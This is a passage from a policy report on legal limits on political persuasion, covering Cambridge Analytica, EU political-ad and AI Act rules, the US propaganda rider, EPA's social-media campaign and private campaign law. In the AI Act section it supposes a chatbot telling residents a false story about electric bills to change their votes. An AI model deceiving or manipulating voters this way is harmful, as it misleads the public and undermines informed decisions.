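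Rivalry with China, the White House's main theme, has done poorly. In the Rainey Center poll, the argument about an AI arms race won only 40% of its pairings, and one about China storing Americans' data won 39%. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) found in April that most voters would choose stricter rules even if that might cost the US its lead. An older randomized test in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* found that messages about an arms race had little effect, with one exception, which reduced agreement that the US should invest more in military AI.

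Campaigns for regulation can also use the rivalry with China. Some conservative men in the Engagious groups worried that if the US regulated its companies, nothing would restrain China's. Most of those men supported a binding international agreement.

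## What did Cambridge Analytica change?

Cambridge Analytica was a political consultancy that used Facebook data to guess the personalities of tens of millions of American voters. When the story became widely known in March 2018, it turned microtargeting into a scandal. The firm probably changed far fewer votes than its reputation suggests, but the scandal has cost Facebook's owner billions of dollars, and the EU has since restricted political targeting. One European regulator has also reprimanded a government body for how it targeted ads for a bill at its own public. That case is the closest precedent for the question of what governments should do about AI.

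### A quiz that collected friends

Cambridge Analytica belonged to a British group of companies called SCL. *Opinion of the Commission*, a US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ruling by Commissioner Noah Phillips, describes what the firm did. Around the start of 2014, the firm learned of research at the University of Cambridge that predicted people's personalities from the Facebook pages they had liked. For example, liking *How to Lose a Guy in 10 Days*, George W. Bush and hip-hop was linked to a conservative and conventional personality.

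Aleksandr Kogan, a psychology lecturer at the university, was valuable because he already had a Facebook app. In April 2014 Facebook announced that apps would lose access to data about their users' friends, but it gave existing apps another year. In June Kogan's new company signed a contract with SCL, and he turned the old app into a personality survey named "thisisyourdigitallife." SCL and Cambridge Analytica paid the costs, which came to more than $500,000.

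A survey company paid Americans a few dollars each to answer questions and connect their Facebook accounts. Kogan used their answers and likes to train a model that could predict personality from likes alone. This let him score their friends, who had not taken the survey. He then matched the profiles to voter records, linking personality scores to registered voters' names and addresses.

About half of the participants at first refused to connect their Facebook accounts. The team then added the promise that "we will NOT download your name or any other identifiable information." The app collected their Facebook user IDs anyway, which lead directly to their profiles. The FTC's case centered on this false promise. About 250,000 to 270,000 Americans used the app, and through them it collected data on 50 to 65 million of their friends, about 185 to 260 per user. Facebook estimated that up to 87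 million people were affected worldwide.

Cambridge Analytica filed for bankruptcy in May 2018 and never answered the FTC's complaint, so the FTC treated the facts as undisputed without a hearing. But British investigators who seized the firm's computers pieced together much the same account. The FTC's final order, which DisputeSoft dates to December 6, 2019, barred the firm from misrepresenting how it protects personal data and required it to protect or delete the data it held. Kogan and the firm's chief executive, Alexander Nix, settled separately and agreed to destroy the data and any algorithms derived from it.

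### What the firm could really do

Cambridge Analytica sold voter profiles and targeted advertising, and its marketing material claimed more than 5,000 data points on each of 230 million American adults. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO, 2020), told Parliament in a letter ending its three-year investigation that this claim may have been exaggerated.

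The letter's partial list of the firm's data in September 2015 makes it possible to check the claim. Voter files held about 50 data points on each of 160 million people, and two data brokers supplied about 500 more. Another supplier had 3,000 on each of 100 million people. The Facebook data covered only 30 million people, with 570 likes each, and the personality data came to ten points per person. Someone in all of these files would have had about 4,100 data points, and anyone outside the Facebook data would have had at most about 3,600. Most of the data was ordinary commercial data that any campaign could buy.

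The methods were ordinary too. The ICO found that the firm mostly used free, widely available software to build its predictive models, and found no sign that it had technology of its own. The models had some success with the people whose data they were trained on, but the ICO thought they were probably much less accurate for anyone else. The county campaign's winning message has a similar problem, because its results look best among the people whose responses were used to choose it. Some of the firm's own staff doubted the models and worried about what its leaders were saying in public.

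None of this proves that the ads failed, since ordinary methods can work. But the ICO could not establish whether any particular campaign had used Kogan's data, although it suspected that the 2016 presidential campaign had. Nobody compared the voters who saw the ads with a control group, and later experiments with personality-matched ads found at best modest effects. A lawyer at the European privacy group noyb has said that since Cambridge Analytica it is "clear that targeted ads can influence democracy." Targeted ads may well do so, but the Cambridge Analytica records are poor evidence for it, and the best source for the firm's power was the firm itself, which was selling its services.

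Cambridge Analytica's role in Brexit was smaller still. The ICO found that Kogan's data on American voters could not have been used in the 2016 referendum, and that the firm's work for Leave.EU was limited to analyzing membership data from the UK Independence Party. Newspapers took the ICO's letter as an exoneration, but Byline Times (2020) objected that it was limited in scope and that informed critics had never alleged the connection it ruled out. The ICO did fine two Leave campaigns, Vote Leave and Leave.EU, and found that poor security had left the Facebook data scattered across Gmail accounts and servers.

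### Who paid, and for what

Facebook, now Meta, has paid most of the money over Cambridge Analytica, and its costs are still growing. *The $459 Million Cambridge Analytica Reckoning Buried in Meta's Teen Safety Settlement* (Kint, 2026) lists most of the American settlements.

| Year | Case | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | FTC, for breaking an earlier privacy order | $5 billion |
| 2019 | US securities regulator, for misleading investors about the risk to user data | $100 million |
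| 2019 | ICO fine | £500,000 |
| 2022 | Users' class action over data sharing | $725 million |
| 2026 | Shareholders' suit against Meta's directors | $190 million |
| 2026 | 46 US states and two territories | $459 million |
| 2026 | New Mexico, which Meta plans to appeal | $25 billion |

A Delaware court approved the directors' settlement in April 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta Settles Cambridge Scandal for $190M* (2026). The suit had sought at least $7 billion and accused the board of agreeing to the FTC's $5 billion penalty partly to protect Mark Zuckerberg from personal liability. The $459 million was part of a much larger settlement in August 2026 over harm to children. Kint reports that, in return, the states gave up future claims about Cambridge Analytica, including those based on facts not yet known.

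New Mexico's case is far larger than the others. In September 2026 a jury found that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law 43,899,720 times. The maximum penalty of $5,000 per violation would have come to $219 billion. *'No corporation is too powerful'* (Hendricks, 2026) reports that on October 21 Judge Francis Mathew set the penalty at $25 billion, or about $570 per violation, and that it will grow by 15% a year until Meta pays. *Meta Hit With $25 Billion Fine in Cambridge Analytica Privacy Case* (Katz, 2026) reports that Meta will appeal, so the final sum could be much smaller. The penalty isn't only for the Cambridge Analytica affair, because the jury also considered what Meta had told users about misinformation and hate speech.

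The people who did the profiling paid very little. SCL Elections, the part of the group that signed the contract with Kogan, was fined £18,000 for ignoring an ICO order. Nix's penalties were bans rather than large fines, including a seven-year disqualification as a company director in Britain. The large penalties punished Facebook for what it told users, investors and regulators about data. They don't restrict choosing political messages by personality when people have knowingly handed over the information, and a chatbot company often has far more of that information than Cambridge Analytica did.

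### The European Commission's ads for its own bill

In September 2023 the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, bought ads on X for a bill to detect child sexual abuse material by scanning online messages. The European Parliament was still considering the bill, which opponents called "chat control" because they thought it could undermine encrypted messaging. The ads began on September 15 and ran for about ten days.

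The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions use personal data, describes the targeting in its *Annual Report 2024* (2025). The Commission chose X users over 18 in certain countries, including the Netherlands. It then included or excluded people who had interacted with posts containing particular keywords, and added people whose interests were similar to those of accounts it had picked. Some keywords referred to political parties, politicians, Eurosceptic or nationalist opinions, and religious beliefs.

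noyb brought the complaint on behalf of a Dutch X user. It says the excluded terms included "brexit," "Christian," Marine Le Pen, Giorgia Meloni and the German party Alternative für Deutschland. In its view the Commission wanted to change Dutch opinion and tried to show the ads only to liberal or left-wing users. The exclusions fit that explanation, though an advertiser might also exclude such terms to avoid angry replies. The outcome didn't depend on the motive.

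EU institutions have their own data protection law, Regulation 2018/1725, which closely follows the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). An institution needs a legal basis for using any personal data. To use special-category data, which means sensitive data about things like political opinions, religion or health, it must also meet a second condition, such as having the person's explicit consent.

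The Commission argued that its job includes informing the public about its bills and why they are needed, so the ads served a task in the public interest. The EDPS found that the Commission had not shown a valid basis for the processing on those grounds, or that it met the conditions for using sensitive data. It reprimanded the Commission on December 13, 2024.

The defense has some merit, since a government that proposes a law ought to explain it, but explaining a bill doesn't require sorting people by their politics or religion. The exclusions also weaken the claim to be informing the public, because a Dutch voter who had shown an interest in Brexit was as entitled to the information as anyone else, and perhaps more likely to argue with it.

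Two parts of the reasoning matter for AI tools. First, the EDPS found that the Commission had processed data about political opinions and religious beliefs, even though it had used keywords as proxies and hadn't asked anyone about their political opinions. Second, according to noyb, the EDPS treated the Commission as a controller, the party legally responsible for why and how the data is used, even though X did the matching and the Commission may never have seen any names. A government that hired a company to run an AI targeting system would probably be in the same position.

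The case was weaker as a deterrent. noyb's timeline of the case, *C073-01 European Commission*, shows that almost 13 months passed between the complaint and the decision, for a campaign that had lasted ten days. The EDPS chose a reprimand, which carries no fine, because the ads had already stopped. Nine civil society groups later complained that X still allowed targeting based on apparently sensitive data. Agence Europe's *Nine civil society organisations urge European Commission to open a new investigation* reports that the advertisers included public institutions.

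The EDPS had already criticized the bill itself in July 2022 (Euronews, 2023), so the bill's supporters might suspect the regulator of bias. But the regulator's legal reasoning would apply equally to ads against the bill, and noyb has brought similar complaints about political targeting by parties in Germany. The decision did not settle whether the Commission could advertise its bills without using sensitive data.

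### Europe's rules on political ads

The Commission had proposed limits on political targeting in November 2021, almost two years before it ran those ads. The resulting law, Regulation 2024/900, has applied in full since October 10, 2025.

The EU regulation covers far more than election ads. An ad counts as political if it comes from a political actor, such as a party or candidate, unless it is purely private or commercial. An ad from anyone else also counts if it is "liable and designed to influence" an election, a referendum, voting behavior, or a legislative or regulatory process, at any level from local to EU. If the invented county were in the EU, a developer's ad against the moratorium and a residents' association's ad for it would both be political. So would an AI company's ads for or against a bill on AI safety. An ad that only praises a data center's jobs is harder to classify, and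 its status depends on things like wording, timing and audience. For example, the developer would struggle to call the ad purely commercial if it ran in the week before the vote.

Political ads must carry a label, name their sponsor, and disclose which process they are meant to influence and whether they were targeted. Online, an advertiser may use personal data to choose who sees an ad only if it collected the data from the person concerned and that person explicitly consented to its use specifically for political advertising. Even with consent, the targeting must not involve profiling with special-category data. The rules also forbid targeting people more than a year below voting age. They exempt a party or similar organization writing to its own members and subscribers.

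Cambridge Analytica's approach would fail these tests in several ways. The friends never gave their data to Kogan or agreed to political ads, and the consumer data came from brokers rather than from the people it described. But the rules still allow a campaign to test 20 messages on volunteers and show the winning message to everyone. They also barely address whether that message is true.

The regulation exempts official information that public authorities give the public, unless the communication is both liable and designed to influence a vote or a legislative process. A county notice about when and where to vote would be exempt, but an ad explaining why voters should reject the moratorium would not. The Commission's 2023 ads look much more like the second. Under today's rules they would probably need a label, and the Commission couldn't have fixed the targeting by asking people for consent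 to use their political views.

### Meta and Google leave the market

Google announced in November 2024 that it would stop carrying political ads in the EU before the rules took effect. Meta made a similar announcement in July 2025 that also covered ads about social issues. Google said the definition of political ads was too broad for it to identify them reliably at scale, and Meta called the requirements unworkable. The regulation doesn't require either company to stop carrying political ads, and a platform could in principle still show labeled ads to everyone in a region.

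Their withdrawal affects both sides of an argument over data centers, but probably not equally. A residents' association with a few hundred euros has lost a cheap way to reach its neighbors, while a developer can still afford television, billboards and a public relations firm. An official with a million followers can reach the public without ads. Campaigns may also shift toward influencers and web pages written for chatbots to cite. A paid influencer post promoting a position on a bill can still count as political advertising, but regulators have a harder time finding it than an ad in Meta's public archive.

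Chatbot companies also gain a little from this. They can promote a policy through their own product without buying ad space. The definition of political advertising includes messages that a sponsor produces in-house, so it might cover a chatbot built to steer its users on a bill. But the rules were written for ads, and no well-known ruling applies them to a chatbot's answers.

### Manipulation and emotion in the AI Act

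The EU's AI Act addresses persuasive software more directly. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that use subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones, to distort people's behavior. The ban applies only if the system appreciably impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A separate ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or a person's social or economic situation.

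The harm condition would make the first ban hard to use against a policy campaign. Suppose a chatbot tells residents a false story about electric bills and 300 of them change their vote. The chatbot used deception and changed decisions, but a prosecutor would still have to show that voting the other way significantly harmed those people or somebody else, which would be difficult when half the county thinks it was the right vote. The Commission's guidelines on the bans also distinguish lawful persuasion from manipulation, so a chatbot that openly argues with accurate facts should be allowed.

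The Act defines an emotion recognition system more narrowly than most people would expect, as one that identifies or infers people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data, meaning data from technical processing of their physical, physiological or behavioral characteristics. This covers software that analyzes faces, voices or heart rates, but not software that reads only the words of a comment. The Commission's guidelines confirm that ordinary sentiment analysis of text is not covered, although software that infers emotion from the way somebody types would be. The county campaign's classifier reads only text, so the definition does not cover it.

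Even for biometric systems, the outright ban covers only workplaces and schools, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons. A developer couldn't use webcams to measure how its employees feel about its ads, but could use them on paid volunteers. From August 2026, anyone who uses such a system elsewhere must tell the people exposed to it. The headset experiment gave weak evidence that people find a chatbot less persuasive once they know about the sensing. If that is right, having to tell people would remove some of the reason to use the technology.

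The Act also classifies some systems as high-risk, which brings duties such as documentation, risk management and human oversight. These systems include emotion recognition and those intended to influence the outcome of an election or referendum, or how people vote, which would include a chatbot that texts voters about a moratorium. Tools that only help to organize a campaign, and whose output voters never see directly, are not high-risk. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025, sought to postpone the high-risk duties to as late as December 2027 but left the definition of emotion recognition and the ban on manipulation unchanged.

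Data protection law applies to text classifiers whether or not the AI Act does, so the gap for them is smaller than it looks. A label such as "angry about the data center deal," attached to a resident's name, records a view on a current political question. If a keyword like "brexit" can reveal political opinions, that label very probably can too. A European campaign that used it to choose which ad the resident saw online would be profiling with special-category data, which the political advertising rules forbid even with consent. A count of how many of the 50,000 comments mention electric bills would be much easier to defend, provided the campaign didn't keep the labels linked to people's names.

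## What may a government say to its own public?

The European rules limit how a government may sort people before it addresses them. US federal rules depend mostly on whether the audience is American and whether it can tell who is speaking. They restrict methods very little, so a federal agency that identified itself in its ads could probably use most of the invented county campaign's techniques. American state courts, and the rules in Germany and Britain, are stricter before a vote.

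### The Smith-Mundt Act

Public diplomacy is government communication meant to influence people in other countries. Its main legal basis in the United States is the Smith-Mundt Act of 1948, which authorized the State Department to spread information abroad through the press, radio and film.

The act's original text did not ban government propaganda at home, though many people remember it that way. It only let members of Congress and the US media examine the material at the State Department, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Public Diplomacy* (2012). Congress first prohibited distribution within the United States in 1972. In 1985 an amendment by Senator Edward Zorinsky also barred the use of public diplomacy money "to influence public opinion in the United States." From 1990 Americans could get the material from the National Archives, but only 12 years after its release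 abroad.

The internet made the distribution ban hard to enforce, since Americans can read an embassy's posts as easily as anyone else. Supporters of lifting the ban also argued that Americans should be able to see what their government was telling foreigners. Some agencies had become overcautious, including the Defense Department, which considered itself bound although the law seemed to cover only the State Department and the government's foreign broadcasters. Opponents replied that material designed to influence foreigners would influence Americans too, and that the ban was one of the few tangible checks on government persuasion.

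The Smith-Mundt Modernization Act, part of a defense bill that became law in January 2013, lifted the distribution ban but kept the ban on influencing opinion. The current text, section 1461-1a of Title 22 of the U.S. Code, applies to the State Department and the Broadcasting Board of Governors (now the US Agency for Global Media, which oversees the Voice of America) and to "no other department or agency of the Federal Government." It covers only their programs under the Smith-Mundt Act and three broadcasting laws. Both agencies may still explain their policies to Americans, and neither has to avoid a medium just because Americans might see the material.

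The Energy or Commerce Department could therefore promote data centers to Americans without breaking this law, and an environmental agency could campaign for limits on them.

Two bills in 2025 sought to restore the old ban. *Lee Introduces Charlie Kirk Act To Ban Government Funded Propaganda* (2025), from the office of Senator Mike Lee, announced the Senate version, named after the conservative activist assassinated the week before. Lee, a Republican, said that the protections "were taken away" in 2013, which is true of the distribution ban but not of the ban on influencing opinion. *Repeal the Smith-Mundt Modernization Act of 2013* (2025), a House bill by Representatives Thomas Massie and Scott Perry, would keep the material from the public for 20 years instead of the earlier 12. Its stated aim is to prohibit "domestic propagandization by the Federal Government," but it restricts only the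 State Department and the US Agency for Global Media, so the Energy Department could still run its ads.

### The propaganda rider

Another rule, the propaganda rider, covers the whole federal government, and Congress has put it in spending laws since 1951. The fiscal 2026 version, section 718, bars spending, including through contractors, on "publicity or propaganda purposes within the United States" that Congress has not authorized.

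Congress has never defined the phrase. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, has developed three categories of forbidden material in its rulings. *There Are No Federal Funds for Propaganda*, a guide by the nonprofit Protect Democracy, gives examples of each. The last column of the table adds an invented example about data centers for each category.

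| Kind | Meaning | A past violation | An equivalent for data centers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert propaganda | The agency hides from the audience that it made the material | The White House drug policy office produced news stories that local TV stations ran as journalism | An agency pays influencers to praise data centers without disclosing it |
| Self-aggrandizement | The material puffs up the agency or its officials | A committee whose only job was to advise the president hired a publicity expert | Ads celebrate the energy secretary as the winner of the AI race |
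| Purely partisan material | The material has no connection with official duties, or aims to help a party or candidate | The Education Department paid for an analysis of whether the media portrayed the Republican Party as committed to education | An agency urges people to vote for candidates who support data centers |

An agency that breaks the rider has spent money it didn't legally have, which usually violates the Antideficiency Act as well. The officials responsible can face suspension or dismissal, and a deliberate violation can bring a fine of up to $5,000 and up to two years in prison. There is no minimum amount. According to GAO advice on similar spending limits, cited by Protect Democracy, even a single retweet counts.

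### EPA's campaign for its water rule

The best-known case about social media concerns a campaign for regulation. In March 2014 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Army Corps of Engineers proposed a rule defining which streams and wetlands the Clean Water Act protects. Many members of Congress opposed it, and EPA promoted it online for more than a year. GAO's *Environmental Protection Agency--Application of Publicity or Propaganda and Anti-Lobbying Provisions* (2015) examined four parts of that campaign.

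The first used Thunderclap, a website that posted one message to many people's accounts at once. EPA created a page under its own name and logo, asked for 500 supporters and got 980. At 2 p.m. on September 29, 2014, Thunderclap posted EPA's message on the supporters' Facebook, Twitter and Tumblr accounts. The message began, "Clean water is important to me. I support EPA's efforts to protect it," and linked to EPA's page about the rule. Thunderclap estimated that it could have reached about 1.8 million people.

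GAO ruled that this was covert propaganda. The 980 supporters knew that EPA had written the message, but the friends and followers EPA wanted to reach did not. To them it looked as if a friend had decided to speak up for clean water. GAO had used the same reasoning in 2004, when the agency that runs Medicare sent ready-made news videos to TV stations. The stations knew where the videos came from, but the viewers didn't.

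GAO allowed a very similar effort under the hashtag #DitchtheMyth. EPA again wrote posts for people to publish from their own accounts, this time to correct what it saw as myths about the rule. This campaign was lawful, unlike the earlier one, because each post ended with "@EPAWater," the agency's Twitter name, which told readers where it came from.

The third part, #CleanWaterRules, was also lawful. EPA posted about the benefits of its rule and asked people to share photos of themselves holding signs with the hashtag. GAO found no self-aggrandizement because the posts praised the rule rather than the agency. GAO also gives agencies wide discretion to promote their policies.

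The fourth part was a blog post in which an EPA communications director explained why clean water mattered to him as a surfer and a beer drinker. He linked to pages by two environmental groups, the Surfrider Foundation and the Natural Resources Defense Council. Both pages had buttons that led to forms for writing to Congress in support of the rule. Bills to block the rule were pending at the time. GAO ruled that EPA had engaged in illegal grassroots lobbying.

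### What EPA replied

In a letter to GAO and congressional leaders, EPA (2016) denied breaking any law. It pointed out that Thunderclap's users chose to take part and could rewrite everything in the message except the link. EPA saw them as people who had accepted an argument and repeated it, not as passive channels. This doesn't answer GAO's objection, since a reader still couldn't tell that a federal agency had written the message.

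EPA made a stronger argument by comparing itself with the Defense Department, which GAO had cleared in 2009. The department had given talking points to retired officers who appeared in the media as military analysts, and had organized travel for them. EPA argued that it had been at least as open with its supporters as the department had been with the officers, and had paid nobody. GAO answered that the department had supplied information, while EPA had written a specific message for others to deliver.

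Language models may make this distinction hard to apply. An agency could give supporters a chatbot that turned its talking points into a different post for each person, in that person's own style. The supporters' friends would be just as unaware of the agency's role. GAO might decide that the agency had still written the messages, since its software produced them, but it doesn't appear to have ruled on such a case.

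EPA also called the ruling on links unworkable, because an agency can't control what another website adds later. The council's page, for example, didn't mention Congress until the reader clicked a second time. GAO replied that an agency doesn't have to track every change but is responsible for the message it chooses to endorse. EPA concluded that no violation had occurred, so it disciplined nobody.

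### Appeals to contact Congress

The lobbying ban that EPA broke, section 715 of that year's spending law, is narrow. GAO finds a violation only if a bill is pending and the agency clearly appeals to the public to contact members of Congress about it. In 2010, GAO cleared a health department website that asked people to sign a letter supporting the president's health-care plans, because the letter was addressed to the president rather than Congress.

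Under this test, an agency could advertise the benefits of a federal law that overrides state AI rules, as long as the ads didn't ask viewers to contact Congress. But some agencies face a stricter rule. EPA's spending law in 2015 also banned any activity that "in any way tends to promote public support or opposition" to an unfinished legislative proposal. Congress could put similar wording in the spending law for any agency that promotes or regulates data centers.

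### The shutdown banners

The next big dispute concerned party politics. On September 30, 2025, as a government shutdown approached, the housing department's website carried a warning that the "Radical Left" would "inflict massive pain on the American people," as Axios' *Trump's Housing Department posts rare partisan shutdown alert* (2025) reported. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) put up a banner about a "Democrat-led government shutdown." At the Education Department, some employees' email accounts automatically sent messages blaming Democrats without the employees' consent, according to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025).

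Common Cause (2025), a group that campaigns for government accountability, asked GAO to investigate the CDC banner and similar emails from the homeland security department. It also asked GAO to investigate the housing department. Housing Secretary Scott Turner replied that the banner was "not about propaganda" and simply told Americans what was going on, according to the *Washington Examiner*'s *Trump officials face complaint over website banners blaming shutdown on Democrats*.

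Common Cause argued that the messages were purely partisan, but GAO's standard for that is hard to meet. The material must be completely devoid of any connection with official functions, and the CDC banner also said that the agency's most important work would continue. One sentence of useful information like that might be enough to keep a partisan message from meeting the standard.

The complaints also cited the Hatch Act, which restricts political activity by federal employees. Two ethics specialists disagreed in the Associated Press' *AP reader question* about whether the agencies had broken it. Kathleen Clark, a law professor, thought they had, by using official websites for partisan messages. Donald Sherman, who runs Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW), thought they had not, because the messages concerned a policy dispute and not an election, though he still called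 the messages "wildly inappropriate."

Enforcement was slow. The office that handles Hatch Act complaints had sent home the staff who work on them because of the shutdown, Cronkite News (2025) reported. In December, CREW's *Letter to Congressional Leadership Requesting Investigation under Anti Deficiency Act* (2025) asked Congress to investigate the spending. The following March, during a lapse in homeland security funding, House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) complained about an airport security video that blamed long lines on a "Democrat shutdown." The watchdog ruled on the 2025 posts in September 2026, almost a year after the complaints. It would not discipline anyone but warned agencies against "derogatory" messaging, Newhouse (2026) reported in *Watchdog won’t discipline agencies over partisan shutdown posts*. GAO doesn't appear to have ruled on the banners.

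Part of the problem is that GAO can only issue opinions. It can't fine an agency or prosecute an official. The Justice Department can prosecute, but it belongs to the same administration as the agency. The agency has to report its own violation, and EPA used its report to deny that it had committed one. GAO is also slow. Its ruling on Thunderclap came 13 months after the public comment period on the water rule had closed, so losing the case did EPA little harm.

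### Why the Constitution offers little help

Opponents of a government campaign usually can't rely on the First Amendment to challenge it. Under the Supreme Court's government speech doctrine, the amendment protects private speakers from government control but doesn't require the government to be neutral when it speaks for itself. In *Pleasant Grove City v. Summum* (2009), the Court held that a Utah city could display some donated monuments in its park and refuse one from a religious group, because the choice of monuments was the city's own message. In 2015, the Court let Texas reject a license plate with a Confederate flag for a similar reason.

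A federal appeals court applied the government speech doctrine to policy advocacy in *Page v. Lexington County School District* (2008). A South Carolina school district had used its website to oppose a state bill, and the court held that the district didn't have to give a supporter of the bill the same access. By this reasoning, a county could use its website to argue for or against a moratorium without offering space to the other side.

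The Court also has not clearly required governments to identify themselves as the source of their messages. In 2005 it treated a federal program's beef ads as government speech, although many of them credited "America's Beef Producers." The duty to disclose comes mainly from the propaganda rider, which Congress has to renew.

The government speech doctrine lets officials try to persuade a private speaker but not coerce one, as the Court confirmed in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). A county could ask a newspaper not to run a developer's ads, but it couldn't threaten to revoke the paper's business license. Otherwise, the main remedy for government speech that people dislike is to vote out the officials responsible, which works less well if the speech is designed to change how people vote.

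### The county campaign under US rules

The federal spending rules would not apply to the hypothetical county, because it would be spending its own money. But suppose the Energy Department wants the moratorium to fail and takes over the campaign. It tests 20 messages, picks one that plays on fear of losing jobs, and sends it under the department's name to residents whom a classifier has labeled anxious.

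The ads would probably survive the propaganda rider. They carry the department's name, so they aren't covert. They promote a policy, not the department, and they don't support a party or candidate. The lobbying ban doesn't apply because the vote is in a county, not Congress. If the department paid a local influencer to deliver the same message without disclosing the payment, that would very likely be covert propaganda, even if the influencer believed every word. GAO ruled this way in 2005 about a commentator the Education Department paid to praise its school reform law.

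These rules therefore protect the public against hidden authorship, but not against a signed ad that uses a person's fear. A resident who reads "Paid for by the Department of Energy" learns who is speaking, but not that the department picked the ad because software had classified the resident as anxious, or that 19 other versions had scored lower.

Two general laws would also limit how the department worked. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, an agency that surveys ten or more people normally needs approval from the White House budget office, after public notice. A message test on 10,500 people would need that approval, so opponents could learn of the test from the notice before the campaign began. The Privacy Act generally forbids federal agencies to keep records of how individuals exercise their First Amendment rights, unless a statute or the individual authorizes it. A list of named residents,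 labeled with the emotions in their letters to the county, looks a lot like such a record.

### Public money in ballot campaigns

State law would be a bigger obstacle if the county ran the campaign itself. In the leading case, *Stanson v. Mott* (1976), a taxpayer sued the head of California's parks department for authorizing more than $5,000 of public spending to promote a $250 million bond measure for parks. The California Supreme Court held that a public agency may not spend public money to campaign for one side of a ballot measure unless the legislature has clearly authorized it. The agency may still give voters a fair presentation of the facts.

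The line between informing and campaigning is often unclear, so the court told judges to look at a communication's style, tenor and timing. It applied this test in *Vargas v. City of Salinas* (2009), after the city mailed residents a newsletter listing the services it would cut if voters repealed a local tax. The list could easily have frightened people, but the court found the newsletter lawful, partly because its tone was moderate and it described decisions the city council had already made.

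New Jersey's highest court had made a similar distinction in 1953, in an opinion by William Brennan, later a US Supreme Court justice. A school board's booklet about a building plan had told people to vote yes and dramatized what would happen if they didn't. Brennan accepted that the board could explain the plan but objected to its using public money to urge only one side, since that money belonged equally to the plan's opponents.

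Under California's rule, the county could publish the expected tax revenue and water use of data centers. It could also report that it would have to close a library without the revenue, if it had already decided to do so. It couldn't pay to distribute the most persuasive of 20 tested messages. The testing might even count against the county in court, because choosing the message that moved opinion most would make it hard to argue that it was only informing people. The rule would also apply to a county that favored the moratorium.

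*Stanson* is also easier to enforce than the federal rider, because California taxpayers can sue over illegal local spending, while federal taxpayers usually have no standing to challenge federal spending. The court added that officials who fail to take due care may have to repay the money themselves. The rule applies only to public money, so a mayor can still give speeches against the moratorium and a developer can pay for ads, though other rules cover private speakers.

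### Germany and Britain

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court set limits on government publicity in March 1977. Before the 1976 federal election, the governing coalition had used public money for ads and brochures about its achievements, and the opposition Christian Democrats sued. The court accepted that a government may explain its policies and that democracy needs it to. But it held that opinion must form among the people and flow to the state, not the other way around, so a government may not use state resources to help the parties in power win an election.

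The court treated an advertising style as evidence of campaigning. Government publicity becomes suspect when promotion outweighs information, or when the government publishes more of it as an election approaches. In the final phase of the campaign, the government may not publish reports on its achievements, but it can still issue neutral or urgent information, such as a health warning.

The German test comes closer than the US rider to regulating how a government persuades. A brochure whose wording software had optimized for emotional effect might fail it even with the government's name on the cover. But the ruling is about parliamentary elections, so it doesn't directly settle what a government may do before a local vote on a data center, or in a year without an election.

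Under the propriety rules for British government communication, civil servants' publicity should relate to the government's responsibilities, be objective and explanatory rather than polemical, avoid party politics, and justify its cost. The rules would allow a campaign explaining why the government wants more data centers, but not one designed to make opponents look like enemies of progress. Citizens can't easily enforce the rules in court, so compliance depends mostly on officials' willingness to follow them.

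The rules for local councils in England fit the invented county better. Under a 2011 government code, councils should not use public money for publicity whose main purpose is to persuade people to hold a particular view on a policy. Councils must take the code into account but don't have to obey it. On paper, it covers persuasion even when no vote is due, whether or not the council signs the material and whether a person or a language model wrote it.

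In Britain, ministers and publicly funded bodies may not publish promotional material in the 28 days before a referendum. In April 2016, well before that period began, the government spent about £9.3 million sending 27 million households a leaflet that recommended voting to remain in the EU. This was lawful, though opponents called it unfair. The same 28-day pause would remove much but not all of an AI campaign's effect, because part of the change in opinion from a chatbot conversation can last a month.

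## What limits bind firms and advocacy groups?

If a developer ran the invented county's campaign and paid for the same 20 messages, California's rule against one-sided campaigning with public money would no longer apply. Private campaigners mainly face disclosure laws, which have large gaps, and the usage rules of the AI companies whose tools they rent. The AI companies are the hardest to restrain because they write those rules and own the chatbots.

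### Why private campaigns have more freedom

In the 1970s, Massachusetts barred banks and business corporations from spending money to influence most referendums. A Boston bank that wanted to oppose a graduated income tax sued, and in *First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti* (1978) the Supreme Court struck down the law 5–4, reasoning that an argument's value to the public doesn't depend on whether a corporation is making it. Three years later, the Court rejected Berkeley, California's $250 limit on contributions to ballot-measure committees. *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010) gave corporations the same freedom to spend independently on candidates. A developer can therefore spend as much as it likes to defeat a moratorium, as can an environmental group trying to pass one.

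*Bellotti* left a small opening for limits. The Court noted that Massachusetts had not shown that corporations were overwhelming other voices in its referendums, so stronger evidence might have mattered. AI that reliably moved a whole electorate might supply that evidence. But *Citizens United* rejected the idea that the government may restrict speech to keep wealthy speakers from having too much influence, and AI's effects on electorates are probably small so far.

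Private campaigns can make many false claims without legal penalty. Minnesota had made it a crime to knowingly or recklessly publish false paid advertising about the effect of a ballot question. In *281 Care Committee v. Arneson* (2014), a federal appeals court struck down that law, partly because opponents could answer false claims themselves. Defamation law still protects people and companies from some falsehoods. But if an advertiser claims that a data center will dry up the county's wells, or that it won't raise anyone's electric bill, it is mostly up to opponents to correct the claim, and they may never see a targeted ad.

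### Who has to reveal the payer

The Constitution protects some anonymous campaigning. Ohio fined Margaret McIntyre $100 for handing out leaflets that opposed a school tax and were signed only "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers," and in 1995 the Supreme Court threw out the fine. Courts are much more willing to let governments require disclosure from large campaigns. In *Citizens United*, eight of the nine justices voted to uphold disclosure rules.

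Most of the gaps are in the laws themselves. Federal donor disclosure rules cover spending on candidates, so a dark-money group such as Build American AI can advertise the benefits of data centers without naming its donors, as long as the ads aren't about candidates. Broadcasters must identify an ad's sponsor, but viewers who learn the group's name still don't know who funds the group.

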